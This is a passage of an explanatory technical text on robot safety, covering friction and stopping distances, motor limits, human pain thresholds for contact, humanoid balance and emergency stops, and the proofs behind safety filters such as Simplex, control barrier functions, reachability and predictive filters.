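| Friction coefficient | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (dry paving) | 0.34 m | 0.94 m | Stops 0.26 m short |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 1.11 m | Stops 0.09 m short |
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 1.28 m | 0.68 m/s |
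| 0.2 (slick ground) | 1.02 m | 1.62 m | 1.28 m/s |

The robot stops in time if the coefficient of friction is above about 0.34. It needs more distance on a descent because gravity pulls it downhill. With a coefficient of 0.2, a five-degree descent increases the total stopping distance from 1.62 m to 2.4 m. With the same friction, the robot can't stop at all on descents steeper than about 11 degrees.

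### Estimating friction

Engineers can measure friction on a patch of ground by locking the robot's wheels at a known speed and measuring how far it slides. If it slides 0.5 m from 2 m/s, the friction coefficient is 0.41. A 5% error in the speed causes an error of about 10% in the coefficient, which depends on the square of the speed. The result holds only for that patch on that day.

During normal operation, a robot needs to estimate friction without skidding, which is much harder than measuring it in a skid. Gentle braking uses a small part of the available grip, so the robot responds in nearly the same way on dry asphalt as on wet leaves. Slowing at 0.1 g without slipping shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1.

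Ojala (2026) compared several methods of estimating tyre-road friction on a simulated car that drove over patches with different friction (*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*). The methods used noisy signals from sensors found in most modern cars, such as satellite positioning, accelerometers and wheel-speed sensors. Eight versions of the usual approach, which updates its estimate during the drive, got the friction coefficient wrong by 0.10 to 0.29 on average. The four better versions ignored the data whenever tyre slip was too small to distinguish from sensor noise.

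Even the smallest of these errors matters for the delivery robot. If its estimate is 0.4 and the true value is 0.3, its software calculates that it will stop 9 cm short of a pedestrian, but the robot hits them at 0.68 m/s. The estimated margins of error don't always reveal such errors. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time, but in two of the eight versions it did so less than 9% of the time.

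Ojala's own method analyses a recording after the drive. It selects the moments when a tyre was slipping by more than about 15%, divides the horizontal force on the tyre by the vertical load, and fits a smooth curve to the results along the route. The average error was 0.05, but the simulated car deliberately accelerated, braked and steered hard. Ojala expects larger errors in ordinary driving, which seldom reaches the limit of grip, and a delivery robot that drives gently would collect very little usable data. Vehicles could share the resulting maps so that the next one slows down before an icy stretch, although a map made before a rain shower may be wrong afterwards.

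The cautious alternative is to assume the lowest friction that the operational design domain allows and choose the speed accordingly. The delivery robot could stop within 1.2 m at about 1.65 m/s if friction were 0.2, and at about 1.25 m/s if it were 0.1, which is typical of ice. A safety filter could enforce these speeds without estimating friction. For a slow robot, the loss of speed seems minor compared with the benefit of removing such an uncertain number from the calculation.

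### What motors, batteries and computers can deliver

When a policy commands more torque than a motor can produce, the motor produces only its maximum. Engineers call this saturation. Suppose the delivery robot's drive motors can brake it with a total force of 200 N. At a total mass of 50 kg, the robot slows at 4 m/s² and stops in 1.10 m. With another 20 kg of groceries, it slows at 2.9 m/s² and needs 1.30 m, even on dry paving. Extra mass does not change the deceleration that friction allows, but it reduces the deceleration the motors can produce, so a policy that learned to brake with a light load may brake too late with a heavy one.

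The maximum torque also changes during a trip. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times the heat. Motor controllers protect hot windings by reducing the current. A robot may therefore have less torque at the top of a long hill than it had at the bottom. A cold or nearly empty battery supplies a lower voltage under load, which reduces the torque a motor can produce at high speed.

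Battery energy limits how far a machine can go and still reach a safe state. For example, a drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air with a 5 m/s tailwind travels outward at 20 m/s over the ground but returns at only 10 m/s, so the return takes twice as long. The drone has to turn round by the time it has used a third of its available energy, and if its policy is to turn round at half, it will not get home.

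Total delay is the sum of many smaller delays. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a humanoid in a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell, where a light curtain (a row of light beams) detects anyone who enters. The curtain takes 11 ms to respond, the safety controller up to 50 ms, the radio link usually 30 to 39 ms and the robot's computer up to 20 ms. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop.

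Ding and colleagues at Siemens put the worst case at about 1.1 s. But the system can wait up to 192 ms for a radio message before it treats the link as lost, which brings the total to nearly 1.3 s. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the standard for placing light curtains, a person would get about 2 m into a cell in 1.3 s, and the cell's shorter side is 1.5 m. The delivery robot has less time to spare. On dry paving, increasing its delay from 0.3 s to 0.43 s uses up its whole margin.

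### Why simulation can teach impossible movements

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, and favors behavior that scores well there. If the simulated motors respond instantly and never overheat, the policy can come to depend on quick, strong corrections that real motors cannot make.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulated physics during training. For example, *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) taught a humanoid to fall with less damage while varying friction from 0.3 to 1.0 and joint damping from half to three times its normal value. A policy trained this way can cope with a range of conditions, but someone has to choose the range, and this one excludes slick ground with a friction coefficient of 0.2.

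Unusually high friction can also make a robot more likely to tip over and its safety monitor less reliable. Sun and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop without falling or hitting something, and tested it under altered physics. Changes in motor response and joint damping made little difference, but raising the friction reduced the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised from 89% to 75%. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which uses up energy. With more grip, the feet stay put and the robot tips over the edges of its feet.

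A high success rate in simulation can be a poor guide to performance on hardware. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a new policy for getting up after a fall with an earlier one, HoST. On flat simulated ground, HoST succeeded in 99% of attempts and the new policy in 96%. On a flat mat in the real world, HoST succeeded once in ten attempts and the new policy every time. The simulation results alone would have favoured the policy that did worse on hardware. Xu and colleagues set up HoST themselves, however, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

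### How hard a robot may touch someone

Robots that work within reach of people will sometimes touch them, so designers also need a limit on how hard that contact can be. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, gives force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. It distinguishes brief impacts from pinching, in which the robot presses steadily on a body part.

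Some of the pressure limits come from a study in which researchers pressed a small metal block against the bodies of 100 people until the pressure began to feel slightly painful. The force limits have a weaker basis because they are estimates from earlier literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) calls them preliminary. The limits for impacts are twice those for pinching, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024).

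Behrens and colleagues replaced the estimates with measurements on 112 people. To test pinching, an operator turned a crank that slowly pushed a metal block or a foam disc against the body, and the subject used a switch to end the test when it began to hurt. To test impacts, the researchers strapped the body part in place and swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at it, slightly faster each time, up to 1.25 m/s. Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

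Han and colleagues also used a pendulum, on 37 men, but left the arm or leg free to move. The table compares the ISO limits for impacts with the results of both studies.

| Place | ISO/TS 15066 | Strapped, foam disc | Free to move, rounded metal | Free to move, metal wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 115 N | 272 N | 168 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 204 N | 311 N | 255 N |

All the measured values are below the ISO limits, and because they are 75th percentiles, three quarters of people would already feel pain at these forces. A robot that complies with the ISO limits can therefore hurt most of the people it hits, though it is less likely to injure them than to cause pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain does. An earlier study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han,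 Park and colleagues, 2022), found that people reached the most pain they could bear at forces above the ISO limits, and that very few of the subjects who reached that point had even minor bruises.

### From permitted force to permitted speed

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring of stiffness k. When two objects collide, the energy available to compress the spring is ½mᵣv². Here v is the speed at which they approach each other and mᵣ is the reduced mass, given by 1/mᵣ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot. A spring that pushes back with force F has stored F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the permitted speed:

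v = F/√(mᵣk)

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a limit of 280 N for brief contact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. If the effective mass of the robot (the part that takes part in the collision) is 20 kg, the reduced mass is 13.3 kg and

v = 280/√(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 m/s

With the 110 N limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the chest, the permitted speed falls to 0.19 m/s. On slick ground the delivery robot reached its obstacle at 1.28 m/s, which corresponds to a force of about 740 N in this calculation. A robot moving at pavement speed therefore has to avoid hitting people, because it can't rely on the contact being gentle.

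Behrens and colleagues call the spring model a considerable simplification, because real tissue stiffens and absorbs energy, but they report that it estimates peak force well. The model does not account for the shape of the surface that hits the person. In the tests on the upper arm, the wedge caused pain at 168 N and the rounded surface at 272 N, so a robot with a sharp corner needs to move more slowly than the formula allows.

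### People the studies left out

Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age (16 to 67) and excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The men in Han and colleagues' 2024 study were between 19 and 32, and the study excluded people with many conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure and musculoskeletal disorders. Neither study included young children or frail people, who are likely to be at home when a household robot is working.

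Pain is a useful limit for healthy workers because it comes well before injury. The margin between the two may be much smaller for someone with brittle bones or fragile skin, and a person with nerve damage may not feel pain in time to pull away. The limits also cover only the contact itself, not a fall that results from it. A push that a healthy worker hardly notices could knock over someone who walks with a frame.

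The formula is likely to be misused for children. A designer who enters a child's smaller body mass, say 10 kg, but keeps the adult limit of 280 N gets a permitted speed of 0.69 m/s, which is higher than the speed for an adult. The lighter body reduces the force, but there is no measured limit for a child's chest to compare it with. A child's head may also be at the height of an adult's chest. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of only 90 N for an impact to an adult's temple. Their limit for the neck is an estimate, because their medical advisers judged tests there too dangerous.

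### Balance and the capture point

Unlike a wheeled robot, a humanoid has to keep correcting its balance even when it has stopped, because most of its mass is high above a small area of support. The simplest model is an inverted pendulum, with the robot's mass at a constant height z above its foot. If the mass is a horizontal distance x from the foot, gravity accelerates it away from the foot at (g/z)x.

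When the robot is moving forward, it can use this effect to brake by placing a foot ahead of its centre of mass. Gravity then slows the body until it passes over the foot. If the foot lands too close, the body still has speed left and topples forward. If it lands too far ahead, the body stops early and falls back. The body comes to rest exactly above the foot when ½v² = ½(g/z)x², which gives

x = v√(z/g)

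The capture point is the spot where a legged robot has to place its foot to come to a stop. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and moving at 1 m/s, the foot has to land about 0.30 m ahead of it.

The step also needs friction. In this model the ratio of horizontal to vertical force on the foot is x/z, or 0.34 here, so the foot would slip on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.2. On that ground, a single step could stop the robot only from speeds up to about 0.6 m/s. Delay matters even more than it does for a vehicle, because a balance error grows exponentially. If the robot's weight is directly over its standing foot and it waits 0.2 s before stepping, the capture point moves from 0.30 m to 0.59 m ahead of that foot, which may be farther than a small humanoid can reach.

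### Emergency stops for legged robots

A traditional emergency stop cuts the power. A robot arm's brakes then engage, or a cart rolls to a halt, and both stay stopped without power or a working computer. A walking humanoid falls when it loses power because its joints go slack and it can't place a foot at the capture point. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a 2025 presentation from the standards body ASTM International, Prather calls stability the top safety concern for humanoids.

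A fallback controller works only while the robot has power. How quickly it can bring the robot to a balanced stand depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down at once, but in mid-step it has to finish the step first. Braking harder does not always help, because an abrupt halt can cause a fall.

Ding and colleagues tested a stop of this kind on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall. They interrupted its communications in four ways, three times each, and every time it came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s. The results are encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a fall in as many as one stop in five. The power switches in a conventional emergency stop have a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has such a figure for the G1's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer.

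In tests with recordings from a real G1, Sun and colleagues' early-stop monitor recognised 94% of the states from which a stop would fail. It also raised false alarms in 30% of the states from which a stop would have worked, so the robot would often interrupt its task unnecessarily.

In simulation, a stricter threshold raised the first figure above 99%, and Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies safety integrity level 2, a rating comparable to performance level d. The argument is weak because the percentage covers only the monitor's predictions, not failures of the computer, the sensors or the stop. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that the monitor alone does not provide the evidence certification requires.

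Other researchers accept that some falls will happen and try to make them less harmful. Meng and colleagues combined a network that predicts falls about 0.4 s before impact with a policy that takes over and controls the landing. They compared it with "damping mode", in which the joints resist movement but don't hold a position. In simulation, the average peak contact force was 1,279 N with the new policy and 3,138 N in damping mode. On a real G1, the peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22% lower, a smaller improvement than in simulation. The policy learned to protect the robot's head and hands, but its training objective did not account for people nearby. It also needs power, so it cannot help when the battery fails.

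Padding protects a falling robot even without power. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. They made the robot fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. It suffered severe damage after one or two hard falls without padding, but survived more than thirty with it. When they pushed the robot over in separate tests, padding reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 123 to 72 MPa.

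These results are better evidence about damage to the robot than about injury to people. When the padded arm struck a punching bag, the peak pressure was 8 MPa, or 800 N/cm². The highest pressure limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for any part of the body is 490 N/cm². The two teams used different sensors, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that being hit by the padded robot is safe.

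A whole-body fall can transfer far more energy to a person than the permitted contact does. In the chest example, that contact stores about 1.6 J in the person's body. A 42 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 m releases about 250 J. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but a tenth would be about fifteen times the permitted amount.

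## Proofs that a safety filter keeps a machine within limits

Measurements of friction, torque and delay show what a machine can do, and a safety filter can stop a learned policy's dangerous commands from reaching it. Engineers can often prove that the filter keeps the machine within its limits, even when they can prove nothing about the policy.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

A machine can satisfy all its constraints and still be outside its safe set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph.

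*Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) uses a simpler machine, a simulated 2 kg weight balanced on a 1 m rod. The rod has to stay within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright, and its motor can exert up to 3 N·m of torque. Beyond a lean of about 9 degrees, gravity exerts more torque than the motor can, so a rod at rest at 12 degrees is within its limit but will fall past it.

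To prove that a machine stays safe, engineers look for a set of states that it never leaves. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if

x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

A set of states S is forward invariant if a machine that starts in S stays in S. If every state in S also satisfies the constraints, a machine that starts there never breaks them. Engineers can rarely calculate the whole safe set, so they usually use a smaller forward invariant set inside it.

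For the delivery robot, S can contain all the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the obstacle. If the obstacle stands still and the robot brakes fully, each centimetre the robot travels shortens both distances by a centimetre. The stopping distance therefore never exceeds the distance to the obstacle, and the robot stops in time.

It is easy to find a forward invariant set that is too small to be useful, such as one that keeps a robot from hitting a wall by never letting it move. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) describes early driverless cars that took the motorway exit because they couldn't find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. With a larger set, the filter has to interfere less often with the machine's work.

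### The Simplex arrangement

The simplest filter switches between two controllers. Researchers described it in 1998 under the name Simplex, as a way to upgrade control software safely. It repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by the end of the cycle.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine within its constraints from that state, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
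4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

The machine starts in a state from which the fallback controller works, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, so the fallback controller always remains available. This proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the filter doesn't become harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when they change the policy.

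A safety filter also works when a person is in control. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had been monitoring the flight and took control only when a crash was imminent.

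In aviation, ASTM's standard F3269 covers such systems. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), applied only to uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still meant mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It divides the filter into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, which is the fallback controller. These parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires, but the complex function they supervise does not have to. A manufacturer can also upgrade that function after certification with little change to the approval. One of the standard's worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

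Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use foundation models, the large neural networks behind chatbots and similar systems. These networks are far too large to verify directly, so engineers would instead verify the layer's fallback controller and monitor.

Switching makes the motors jerk if the policy keeps pushing towards the edge of the set, because the filter repeatedly takes control and hands it back. Designers can make the fallback controller run for a minimum time after each switch, but the policy then spends less time in control.

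### A stopping-distance filter for the delivery robot

A Simplex filter can require that the robot's stopping distance, as derived earlier, stay within the distance D to the nearest obstacle:

0.3v + v²/(2μg) ≤ D

The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can.

The robot detects obstacles only within 1.2 m, so when its path looks clear, the filter has to allow for one appearing at that distance. Setting D = 1.2 and solving for v gives the highest speed the filter can permit.

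| Friction that the designer assumes | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (dry paving) | 2.39 m/s |
| 0.2 (slick ground) | 1.66 m/s |

This calculation assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay. If the policy is accelerating at 1 m/s² when an obstacle appears, the robot gains another 0.3 m/s before the brakes act. A robot initially moving at 2.39 m/s on dry paving would then stop after 1.37 m, 17 cm too far. The monitor therefore has to check the speed the robot will have when braking begins.

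### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the sudden switch with a gradual restriction. It is based on a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942. Suppose a smooth function h(x) is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Under mild conditions, the set is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases at the edge, which means that a machine at the edge always moves inwards or along it.

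A filter that checks only the edge acts at the last moment. A control barrier function also limits how fast h may fall inside the set:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under command u, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large, so the inequality allows almost any command. Near the edge, it allows h to fall only slowly, and at the edge it doesn't allow h to fall at all.

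In each control cycle, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x), with u within the actuators' limits

For many machines, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve quickly.

Suppose the delivery robot's map shows a closed gate ahead, so that it knows the distance D well before its sensors detect anything. A suitable function is the spare stopping distance, h = D − 0.3v − v²/(2μg). If u is the robot's acceleration, the inequality becomes

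u ≤ (αh − v)/(0.3 + v/(μg))

The filter passes on the lower of the policy's acceleration and this upper limit. At 2 m/s on dry paving with α = 1 per second, the robot has to start slowing 2.94 m from the gate. With α = 5 per second, it can start at 1.34 m. A switching filter would not intervene until 0.94 m and would then brake fully. A larger α restricts the policy less but requires harder braking later.

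The designer also has to show that the machine can always satisfy the inequality. At the edge of the set, where h = 0, a robot moving at 2.39 m/s has to slow at 3.4 m/s². Dry paving allows 5.9 m/s², so the robot can brake hard enough.

This check is easy for a simple wheeled robot and very hard for a humanoid with dozens of joints. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that no general method exists for finding a valid function. Hand-designed functions can be unsafe or so cautious that they prevent useful work. A neural network can learn a function from data, but a small error in the network may break the guarantee at some point on the edge.

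He, Shi and colleagues allow for the network's error by making the learned function satisfy stricter conditions than safety requires. The function remains valid as long as the error is smaller than the extra margin, so someone still has to bound the error over the whole set. They also train the network to evaluate a state and a command together, in a form that keeps the optimisation in each cycle simple.

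### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

When nobody can find a barrier function, a computer can sometimes calculate the whole safe set by treating safety as a game between two players. One chooses the machine's commands to avoid a violation, while the other chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step, to cause one. The safe set contains every state from which the first player can prevent a violation whatever the second does.

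Let g(x) be the margin by which the machine satisfies its constraint, such as its clearance from a pedestrian. The value Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin that will occur between step k and the final step H if both sides play as well as they can:

V_H(x) = g(x)

Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) }

The computer starts at the final step and works backwards. At each state it tries every command, finds the worst disturbance w for each, and keeps the command with the best worst case. It then records the smaller of this result and the present margin as V. After enough steps the values usually stop changing, and the states where V is at least zero form the safe set.

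A filter can then look up V and pass the policy's command if V will still be at least zero after the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it substitutes the best command from the calculation. In theory, no filter that guarantees safety can interfere less with the policy.

Allowing for an opponent can change the limits greatly. Suppose a pedestrian may walk towards the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s. On dry paving, the robot can then travel at no more than 1.15 m/s if it is to stop before they meet, less than half the 2.39 m/s that is safe when obstacles stand still. Assuming that the pedestrian can run would lower the limit further. The designer has to decide what people might do, and allowing the opponent too much freedom leaves the robot unable to move in a crowd.

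The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for the two variables of their pendulum, angle and rotation speed, and the calculation took about a minute on a laptop. At 100 points per variable, a grid for six variables has a trillion points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, which is enough for a simple vehicle but not a humanoid.

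Neural networks can approximate the value function for machines with more state variables. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one for a car with eight, including steering angle and engine force. The network also takes the friction coefficient and the shape of the track as inputs, so it can be used for many surfaces and tracks. However, the safety proof does not hold for the approximation, and Sahin and colleagues describe their learned set as uncertified. They later used the network on a full-size car.

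### Predictive filters

A predictive filter searches for a safe plan in each cycle instead of calculating the safe set in advance. The plan must begin with the policy's command and end, a second or two later, in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. For the delivery robot, that set could be "standing still on the pavement". Every step must also satisfy the constraints and stay within the actuators' limits.

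If the filter finds a plan that starts with the policy's command and ends in a safe stop, it passes the command on. If not, it applies the first command of whichever stopping plan starts closest to the policy's command. It plans again in the next cycle, so the robot may never carry out the rest of any plan. The robot can keep moving as long as a safe stop remains possible in every cycle.

The proof uses induction. If the filter found a plan in the last cycle and applied its first command, the remaining steps still lead to the final set. By the definition of that set, some command keeps the machine there for one more step. Adding that command to the remaining steps gives a complete plan for the current cycle. So if the filter finds a plan at the start, one exists in every later cycle.

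A version that needs less computation checks only one plan, in which the machine carries out the policy's command and the fallback controller then brings it to rest. For the delivery robot, this is the stopping-distance filter again. A filter that can also plan to steer around an obstacle may safely allow a higher speed, because stopping is no longer the only way to avoid a collision.

The basic proof assumes that the machine moves exactly as the model predicts. To allow for bounded disturbances, some filters surround the plan with a "tube" that contains every path the machine might take, and require the whole tube to avoid obstacles. A wide tube may not fit through a gap that the robot could easily have passed through.

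### What the four constructions need and cost

| Construction | What engineers must supply | Work in each control cycle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A fallback controller and the states from which it works | Very little | Abrupt switching, often a small set |
| Control barrier function | A function h that always satisfies the inequality | A small optimisation | No general way to find h |
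| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model and limits on the disturbance | A lookup, after a long calculation in advance | Impractical beyond about six state variables |
| Predictive filter | A model and a small final safe set | A much larger optimisation | Needs a fast computer on board |

Wabersich and colleagues compared all four filters on their pendulum. For six seconds, the desired command alternated between full torque in each direction, which would have pushed the pendulum past its limits without a filter. All four kept it within them. The switching filter had a small safe set and made the motor chatter. Reachability gave a much larger safe set with less chatter. The barrier function acted smoothly, but its safe set was smaller than reachability's.

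The predictive filter changed the desired commands less than any other method when it planned one second ahead, but the most when it planned only a tenth of a second ahead. It also needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other methods.

For comparison, the team calculated what an ideal filter would do if it had all the future commands in advance. The ideal filter intervened during the first two seconds and then let every later command through. Real filters can't do this because they don't have access to the policy's future commands.

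Engineers can also combine the methods, using reachability to find a large safe set and a barrier function to control the machine smoothly within it. For a small delivery robot that can always stop, a stopping-distance rule is probably enough. The more demanding methods are worth the extra work when stopping isn't always safe or when a larger safe set makes the machine much more useful.

### Conditions on which the proofs depend

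Suppose a designer assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6, and the robot drives onto ground where the coefficient is 0.2. The filter lets the robot travel at 2.39 m/s. When an obstacle appears 1.2 m away, the filter brakes at once, but the robot needs 2.17 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.95 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees a stop within 1.2 m only when the friction coefficient is at least 0.6.

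All four constructions depend on conditions like this one:

- The difference between the model and the real machine stays within a stated bound.
- The filter has the machine's true state, or a range that certainly contains it.
- The actuators can deliver the commands that the proof relies on.
- No command can reach the motors without passing through the filter.
- At least one available command satisfies all the constraints together.

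Researchers have ways of dealing with each condition, but most of them cost speed or weaken the guarantee.

### Allowing for errors in the model

The most cautious approach is to design for the worst case. If the delivery robot's filter always assumes a friction coefficient of 0.2, the permitted speed falls by 30%, even on dry days. Such a filter can interfere severely with the control of faster vehicles. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a low-grip road in which a barrier function based on the ordinary model failed. A robust version completed the course but was active 86% of the time.

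Engineers can also learn the size of the error from data. They record how the machine moves, compare this with the model's prediction, and fit a statistical model to the difference. They often use Gaussian process regression, which also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The filter can then use small margins where there is plenty of data and large ones elsewhere. The resulting error bounds normally hold with a stated probability, so the hard constraint becomes a probabilistic one. The bounds also depend on the machine operating on surfaces similar to those in the data.

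A third approach adjusts the model during operation. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) compares a robust and an adaptive filter in a simulation where one car follows another and an unknown force resists its motion. The robust filter kept an unnecessarily long gap, while the adaptive one came closer to the true limit. The proof for the adaptive filter holds even if its estimate of the force never becomes exact. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) presents a filter that similarly relaxes its margins as the machine follows its reference path more closely, and keeps the guarantee.

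These proofs cover unknown quantities that stay within known limits. Friction is harder to handle because it can change within a single step. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients for cars of 0.7 to 0.9 on dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 on wet roads and 0.2 to 0.4 on ice. It uses a statistical estimator to update the coefficient during the drive.

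Sahin and colleagues tested how accurate the friction estimate has to be by giving their filter wrong values in simulation. The filter kept the car on the track when the error was no more than about 0.10. When the true value was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the car left the track in 73% of trials. The estimators in Ojala's comparison, which updated their values during the drive, had average errors of 0.10 to 0.29, so most would not have been accurate enough for this filter.

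Assuming too little friction didn't always help either. When the true value was 0.92 and the assumed value was 0.72, the car left the track in 40% of trials, because corrections meant for a slippery road worked badly on a grippy one. A low assumption is safe for a robot that only has to brake, but it may not be for a car cornering near its limit with an uncertified filter. Sahin and colleagues also tried using the most cautious answer across friction values within 10% of the estimate. When the estimate was correct, this prevented every violation and, in most cases, reduced speed only slightly.

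An estimator can't measure a surface the vehicle hasn't reached without a forward-looking sensor or a map of the road ahead. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this problem on a motorway with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and a patch of black ice where it is 0.25. The friction estimate changes only once the car is on the ice, where the obstacles are too. Braking there takes four times the usual distance, and the car may already be outside its safe set by the time the filter has the correct value.

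### Meeting the other conditions

If the robot's distance sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm, the filter can use 1.1 m in place of 1.2 m, which lowers the permitted speed on dry paving from 2.39 to 2.24 m/s. More generally, the filter has to accept only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. This works when the error is bounded, but there is no useful bound on the error of a detector that misses a pedestrian completely. The filter also has to allow for people hidden behind corners. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that assumes somebody may be just out of view and checks that the robot will detect them before a collision becomes unavoidable.

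A filter also has to allow for weak actuators. One based only on friction would permit a speed of 2.39 m/s, but the fully loaded delivery robot slows at 2.9 m/s² and would need 1.71 m to stop from that speed. The designer therefore has to use the lower of the motors' and the ground's braking limits, and either measure the load or assume the heaviest one.

Preventing commands from reaching the motors without passing through the filter mostly takes disciplined engineering. A maintenance tool or a remote-control mode may send commands directly to the motor controller, and the proof doesn't cover them. A less obvious bypass exists if the filter skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence, because an overconfident policy can then get any command through.

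Finally, two constraints can conflict. The delivery robot may have to keep clear of a pedestrian in front and a cyclist approaching from behind, without enough room to do both. The optimisation then has no solution, and without further instructions the filter has no command to send. A common remedy is to add slack variables, which let the machine break a constraint but add a penalty to the optimisation when it does. If the penalty is large enough, the filter breaks a constraint only when it can't satisfy them all. Wabersich and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee a return to the safe set afterwards.

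The designer also has to decide which constraint the filter should violate first when it can't satisfy them all. The designer can give each constraint a different penalty, but the filter may then violate an important constraint to avoid violating several minor ones. A strict ranking avoids this. The filter first makes the violation of the most important constraint, such as avoiding contact with a person, as small as possible, and then applies the next constraint only to the commands that achieve that minimum. A ranking doesn't restore the original proof, but it makes the machine's behaviour predictable in these cases.

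### When a guarantee survives a new policy

Companies retrain their policies often, so they would like to prove a filter safe once and have the proof still hold after retraining. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible and shows that it is not possible with a common way of checking commands.

Suppose a policy proposes commands one at a time, and a statistical test wrongly accepts a dangerous command 5% of the time. If the test rejects one, the policy tries another. When all the candidates are dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting one within ten tries is

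1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a safety filter has a 5% chance of passing each unsafe command and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 unsafe commands passes is 92%. The policy doesn't have to be malicious, because many planners generate several options and use the first that passes. If the errors always occur together, retrying leaves the chance at 5%, but if they never occur together, ten tries raise it to 50%. A 5% error rate for a single command therefore doesn't limit the risk for the whole system to 5%.

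The solution is to certify the whole set of permitted commands before the policy chooses one. For the delivery robot, the filter might permit every command that keeps the speed below 1.66 m/s. The set may still contain an unsafe command, for instance because the ground is more slippery than assumed, but the chance of this doesn't grow with the number of commands the policy tries. Wan and colleagues prove that for a single decision, in the worst case over all possible policies, the probability of carrying out an unsafe command equals the probability that the set contains one.

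Over a whole trip, they obtain the bound

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

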